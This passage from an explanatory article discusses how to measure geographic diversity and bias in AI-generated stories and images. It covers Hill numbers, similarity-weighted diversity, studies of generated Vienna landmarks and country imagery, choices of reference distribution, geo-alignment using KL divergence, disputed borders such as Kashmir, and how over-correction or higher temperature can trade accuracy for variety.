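At order 2, for example, the value in the first row is 1/(0.84² + 0.16²) = 1.37. Answers to the second prompt are split almost equally, but between only two countries, so an even distribution is not necessarily a varied one.

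The number of replies also limits how much variety the test can measure. If a model were equally likely to name each of the 193 members of the United Nations, 200 replies would include only about 125 of them, and the order-2 number would be about 98. Two hundred replies are easily enough to expose a default like Japan, but they would make a very varied model look less varied than it is.

### Similar places: pictures of Vienna

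Two churches add less variety to a set of pictures than a church and an opera house. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, take this into account with a measure called the Leinster–Cobbold number. At order 2 it is

D = 1 / Σ (pᵢ × pⱼ × zᵢⱼ)

The sum covers every pair of places, including each place paired with itself. The similarity z is 1 when a place is paired with itself and lower for two different places. If z is 0 for every pair of different places, the result is the ordinary Hill number; otherwise it is smaller.

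The researchers used Wikidata to measure how similar two landmarks are. They counted the links, d, on the shortest path connecting the landmarks through their building types, and set the similarity, z, to 1/(1 + d). St. Stephen's Cathedral and the Karlskirche, both churches, are three links apart, so z is 0.25. The cathedral and the Vienna State Opera are four links apart, so z is 0.20.

Suppose half the pictures show the cathedral and half show the Karlskirche. The ordinary diversity number is 2, and the similarity-sensitive one is 1.60. If the opera house replaces the Karlskirche, the similarity-sensitive number is 1.67. The measure ranks the two pairs correctly, but they differ by only 0.07. Most of the drop from 2 occurs because even the least similar landmarks in the study have a similarity of 0.20. The finding that diversity falls once similarity counts is therefore mostly a product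 of the formula. A scale that gave unrelated buildings a similarity near 0 would be more informative.

In the test itself, the researchers gave each model the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna." 30 times and recorded the main landmark in each picture. These order-2 numbers for four OpenAI models are recalculated from their list, leaving out pictures with no identifiable landmark:

| | Pictures with a landmark | St. Stephen's Cathedral | Hill number | With similarity |
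|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 20 | 14 | 1.90 | 1.61 |
| DALL·E 3 | 27 | 22 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| GPT Image 1 | 30 | 29 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 30 | 18 | 2.41 | 1.84 |

GPT Image 1 drew the cathedral 29 times and the Karlskirche once. GPT Image 1.5, the newest of the four, was the most varied, so the trend towards less variety does not hold for every model.

Liu and colleagues report a different ranking, in which DALL·E 2 generally leads on the Hill number and GPT Image 1.5 leads only when similarity is taken into account. This is probably because their Hill number includes the ten DALL·E 2 pictures without an identifiable Viennese landmark. Counting these as one more landmark raises DALL·E 2's score to 2.90. Several of these pictures looked like buildings in other cities, including Milan Cathedral and Ulm Minster, so a model can get a higher diversity score by drawing the wrong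 city.

A picture with the right landmarks can also be false. One image that GPT-4o produced with OpenAI's image model showed Vienna's cathedral in front of the opera house, although you can't see them that way from any real viewpoint in the city.

### Generated pictures and real photographs

Real photographs give some idea of how much variety to expect. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) generated 160,000 images with four open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They asked for ten things, such as a house or a car, in each of 16 countries. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer questions about each picture, such as what kind of road it showed. Its answers were right 86% of the time in a sample that people had also labelled.

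For each question, the score is

(D − 1) / (number of possible answers − 1)

where D is the order-1 Hill number of the answers. A score of 0 means that every picture has the same answer, and 1 means that all the answers are equally common. For example, 77% of the generated pictures of cars in Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road. If there were four possible answers and the other three shared the rest equally, the score would be 0.40.

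Basu and colleagues then scored GeoDE, a collection of photographs contributed by people in many countries. The real photographs scored 0.60 for the appearance of the objects, compared with 0.44 for the generated images. For backgrounds, the scores were 0.42 and 0.31. The photographs aren't a random sample of each country's houses and cars, so 0.60 is only a rough target, but it is more sensible than 1 because no country has equal numbers of every kind of house. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made 88% of its British houses brick, which may be close to the real share, and 99% of its Egyptian houses stone, which is less plausible.

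The images of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, averaging 2.31 on a five-point scale of affluence. Those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53. As with ratings of night-time light, a link with wealth isn't an error by itself, but it is one if the model makes India look poorer than real photographs do. FLUX.1 largely avoided the gap by making nearly everything look polished, but its images were also very alike. It would do well on an average rating, even though making nearly every place look polished and alike is also a distortion.

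*GeoFidelity-Bench* (2026) compares generated street views with real photographs of the same named street blocks in 25 cities. This can show whether a picture resembles the right street, whereas *GeoDiv* measures only how much a set of pictures varies.

Stories can't be checked against a reference in the way that generated images can be compared with photographs. Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024), in *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, had GPT-4 and four smaller models, all now old, write stories and travel tips for places in 190 countries. Hardship appeared in 47% of the stories set in Sub-Saharan Africa and 20% of those set in North America. The travel tips for Sub-Saharan Africa were about 40% less distinctive, measured by how rarely their words appeared in tips for other places. The generic tips are the clearer fault, because generic advice is less useful to a traveller anywhere, whereas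 nobody can say what share of stories about a region should involve hardship.

### What the right spread would be

A reference distribution answers that question for a particular set of outputs, and several are usually defensible. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about fishing villages and sets them in four invented countries. The table compares the settings with equal shares, with population, with how many people fish for a living (a measure of relevance), and with where the users live:

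| | Model's stories | Equal shares | Population | Fishing | Users' locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avela | 40 | 25 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| Borona | 30 | 25 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Cadria | 20 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Demar | 10 | 25 | 40 | 5 | 70 |
| Stories that would have to move | | 20 | 40 | 5 | 60 |

The last row is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Every column uses the same stories. They are almost ideal when judged by who fishes, with Avela appearing slightly too rarely, but Avela appears four times too often when they are judged by population.

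The Hill number can't show whether the model's stories match the population distribution, because it ignores which place is which. The stories and the population column both have an order-2 Hill number of 3.33, although each country's share differs between them. Matching the real world's diversity is therefore a much weaker requirement than matching its distribution.

The choice of reference matters much less for a strong default. Japan and Canada together have about 2% of the world's people and about 1% of its countries. At least 98% of GPT-5.1's replies to "Name a country, please." would have to change to match either countries' shares of world population or an equal share for each country. Only a reference tied to the user's location would change the verdict. If every user were in Japan and wanted a local answer, 84% of the replies would already be right.

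Published results can depend heavily on this choice. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared generated people with US Census shares. The two models closest to those shares had average distances of about 0.31, so roughly 31% of their pictures would have to show someone from a different group to match the Census. But for one prompt, the low shares of Black and Hispanic people resembled their low shares in the technology industry. Those pictures are skewed relative to the whole population but may be accurate for that industry's workforce.

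In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) estimated which countries the captions in Re-LAION, a large collection of training images, referred to. For each kind of object, they compared the countries' shares of the images with a separate real-world figure, such as how many houses or beaches each country has. A country with 2% of the world's houses counted as overrepresented if it had at least 3% of the house images, and as underrepresented if it had less than about 1.3%. For houses, 47.5% of countries were underrepresented and 14.5% were overrepresented. For jewellery, 14.1% were underrepresented and 70.8% were overrepresented.

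An earlier study of language models by Schwöbel and colleagues used English-speaking population as its reference, with a threefold threshold. That reference makes sense if the aim is to serve people who write in English. However, far fewer mentions of Brazil would be acceptable under it than under total population, so a study's reference has to match the purpose of the outputs.

### Geo-alignment

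Janowicz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Truth?*, let the right spread vary with the question and the place. They call a system geo-aligned if, for every question q and geographic context g,

D(L, S) < ε

Here L is the distribution of locally appropriate answers, S is the distribution of the system's answers, D measures the difference between them, and ε is the largest acceptable difference.

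Their example is the question "Can I buy pseudoephedrine over the counter?" Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that some countries restrict or ban and that sports authorities have monitored or banned. The appropriate answers for the United States, with invented proportions, are compared with those of two imaginary systems:

| | Appropriate answers (L) | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|
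| "With an ID." | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.70 |
| "Requires prescription." | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| "Careful with doping." | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

For D they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ L × ln(L/S). For the first system this is

0.80 × ln(0.80/0.998) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.001) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.001) = 0.770

(The paper gives 0.771.) The same calculation gives 0.029 for the second system. The first system scores worse because it almost never gives two of the three appropriate answers. The prescription answer alone adds 0.75, so the measure penalizes omitting an answer far more than giving it slightly too often.

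The result depends heavily on how large an area g covers. If the question comes from a state where an ID is enough, and the user has no interest in competitive sport, the appropriate distribution is 1, 0, 0. The first system's divergence then falls to ln(1/0.998), or 0.002, while the second's rises to ln(1/0.70), or 0.36, so the first system is much better for this user even though it looked worse for the whole country.

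A spread of answers is therefore a poor goal when the law gives one answer for each place. Someone at a pharmacy needs the rule that applies there, and an 80% chance of hearing it isn't good enough. A system could look up the current rule, or ask which state the user is in if it doesn't know. Janowicz and colleagues expect retrieval to handle clear legal differences, such as drinking ages. They think differences in attitude are harder, such as how people weigh privacy against convenience.

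In those cases, L is hard to find. A survey could supply it for some questions, but many places have little data, and opinions differ within every region. Some regions don't have agreed boundaries. *Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions* (Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) examines how models represent areas such as the Levant and the Bible Belt. A checker could compare the model's answers about a town with the share of people who would include it in such a region, since the town can't be marked as simply inside or outside.

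### Disputed borders

Official maps of Kashmir conflict because India, Pakistan and China each control part of the region and have overlapping claims. If a checker uses a government's official map as the reference, the sentence "Gilgit is in India" passes with India's map and fails with Pakistan's. Either verdict would be grounded in an official source. Adding more maps doesn't help, because the conflict comes from the governments' claims rather than missing records.

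Google Maps draws some disputed borders differently depending on where the user is. *Whose Truth?* goes further, arguing that a system can't make statements about Kashmir without knowing the user's origin and current location. This is true of a one-word answer to "Which country is Gilgit in?" but too strong as a general rule. "Pakistan administers Gilgit, and India claims it" is equally true for a reader in Delhi, Islamabad or Vienna.

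Splitting an answer about a disputed town into atomic claims makes most of it checkable. The answer might cover who governs the town, who claims it, and who has the right to it. Sources on different sides can agree on the first two. No map can establish the third, so the answer should attribute any position on it to whoever holds that position. A checker can also look at whether the model attributes contested claims or states them as fact.

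A model's wording can favour one side even when every underlying fact is correct. For example, it could describe one government's control as "administration" and another's as "occupation". To test for this, a checker could ask the same question in several languages and from several locations, then compare which claims the model attributes to a source and which it states as fact.

### When more variety means more falsehoods

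Attempts to make AI outputs more diverse can make them false. In 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of Black, Asian and female soldiers of Nazi Germany, which Janowicz and colleagues describe as a likely over-correction.

If 100 such pictures show four groups of people equally often, their order-2 number is 4. An accurate set would score close to 1, so the false set does about four times better on this measure.

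A request for "a doctor" doesn't specify where or when the doctor works, so a wide range of people would be accurate. "A German soldier in 1943" specifies both, so the range that matches the historical record is narrow. A correction that adds the same variety to both requests will improve the outputs for the doctor but make those for the soldier less accurate.

Some requests fall in between. *Whose Truth?* mentions pictures of company leaders with equal numbers of men and women, which don't match current statistics. Such pictures are misleading in a report on who runs companies today, but they may be what a school wants for a careers poster. The developer can't resolve this with better data, because the two uses need different references.

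Raising the temperature has a similar drawback. Liu and colleagues report that variety generally rose with temperature across the 297 kinds of place, but that this may have reduced accuracy. A higher temperature makes unlikely answers more likely, whether or not they are true. In an invented example, a model asked for a wetland at a temperature of 1 names the Everglades with a probability of 90%, five other real wetlands with 1.8% each, and ten places that aren't wetlands with 0.1% each. At a temperature of 2, the probability of the Everglades falls to 49% and the total for the other real wetlands rises from 9% to 35%, but the total for wrong answers also rises, from 1% to 16%.

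A program that draws at random from a checked list of wetlands would avoid this trade-off. The list would have to include lesser-known places, or the program would still pick mostly the default ones. But giving every wetland an equal chance would favour countries that have listed many small ones.

### Whether answers should depend on location

The best argument for adapting answers to a user's location is that some facts differ between countries. Advice about a medicine can be correct in one country and illegal to follow in another. When Janowicz and colleagues asked several AI systems about pseudoephedrine in June 2025, many gave only a US answer. A system that ignores location therefore often treats every user as American. Norms differ too. Most image models draw wedding dresses in white, although brides in several cultures wear red or yellow.

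Adapting answers to a user's location also has drawbacks. The system needs to know where the user is, which gives the company sensitive information. Location is also an imperfect guide to what someone wants, because a Peruvian student in Vienna may be asking about Lima. Two people shown different borders may not know that they disagree. And once a system changes its account of the world to suit each country, a government can press for the version it prefers. Janowicz and colleagues warn of a fine line between sensitivity to context and political influence or censorship.

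Local answers don't necessarily give any user more variety, either. Suppose a model has equal numbers of users in ten countries and always names the user's own country. The pooled answers have a Hill number of 10, so an audit of them would look excellent, but each user sees only one country. The model has only replaced one default for everybody with a separate default for each group. Checkers therefore need to measure variety within each location as well as across all of them.

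These arguments support different policies for different questions. When the correct answer depends on where someone will act on it, as with questions about a medicine or the drinking age, a system should answer for that place. For a holiday or a story, it should offer a range of places unless the user asks for somewhere local. It should give every user the same account of who controls a territory.

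Whatever the policy, the answer should name the place it assumes. "You can buy it with an ID" may be true or false depending on where the reader is. Adding "In Oregon" gives the claim the same meaning for every reader, and a checker can compare it with Oregon's current rules.
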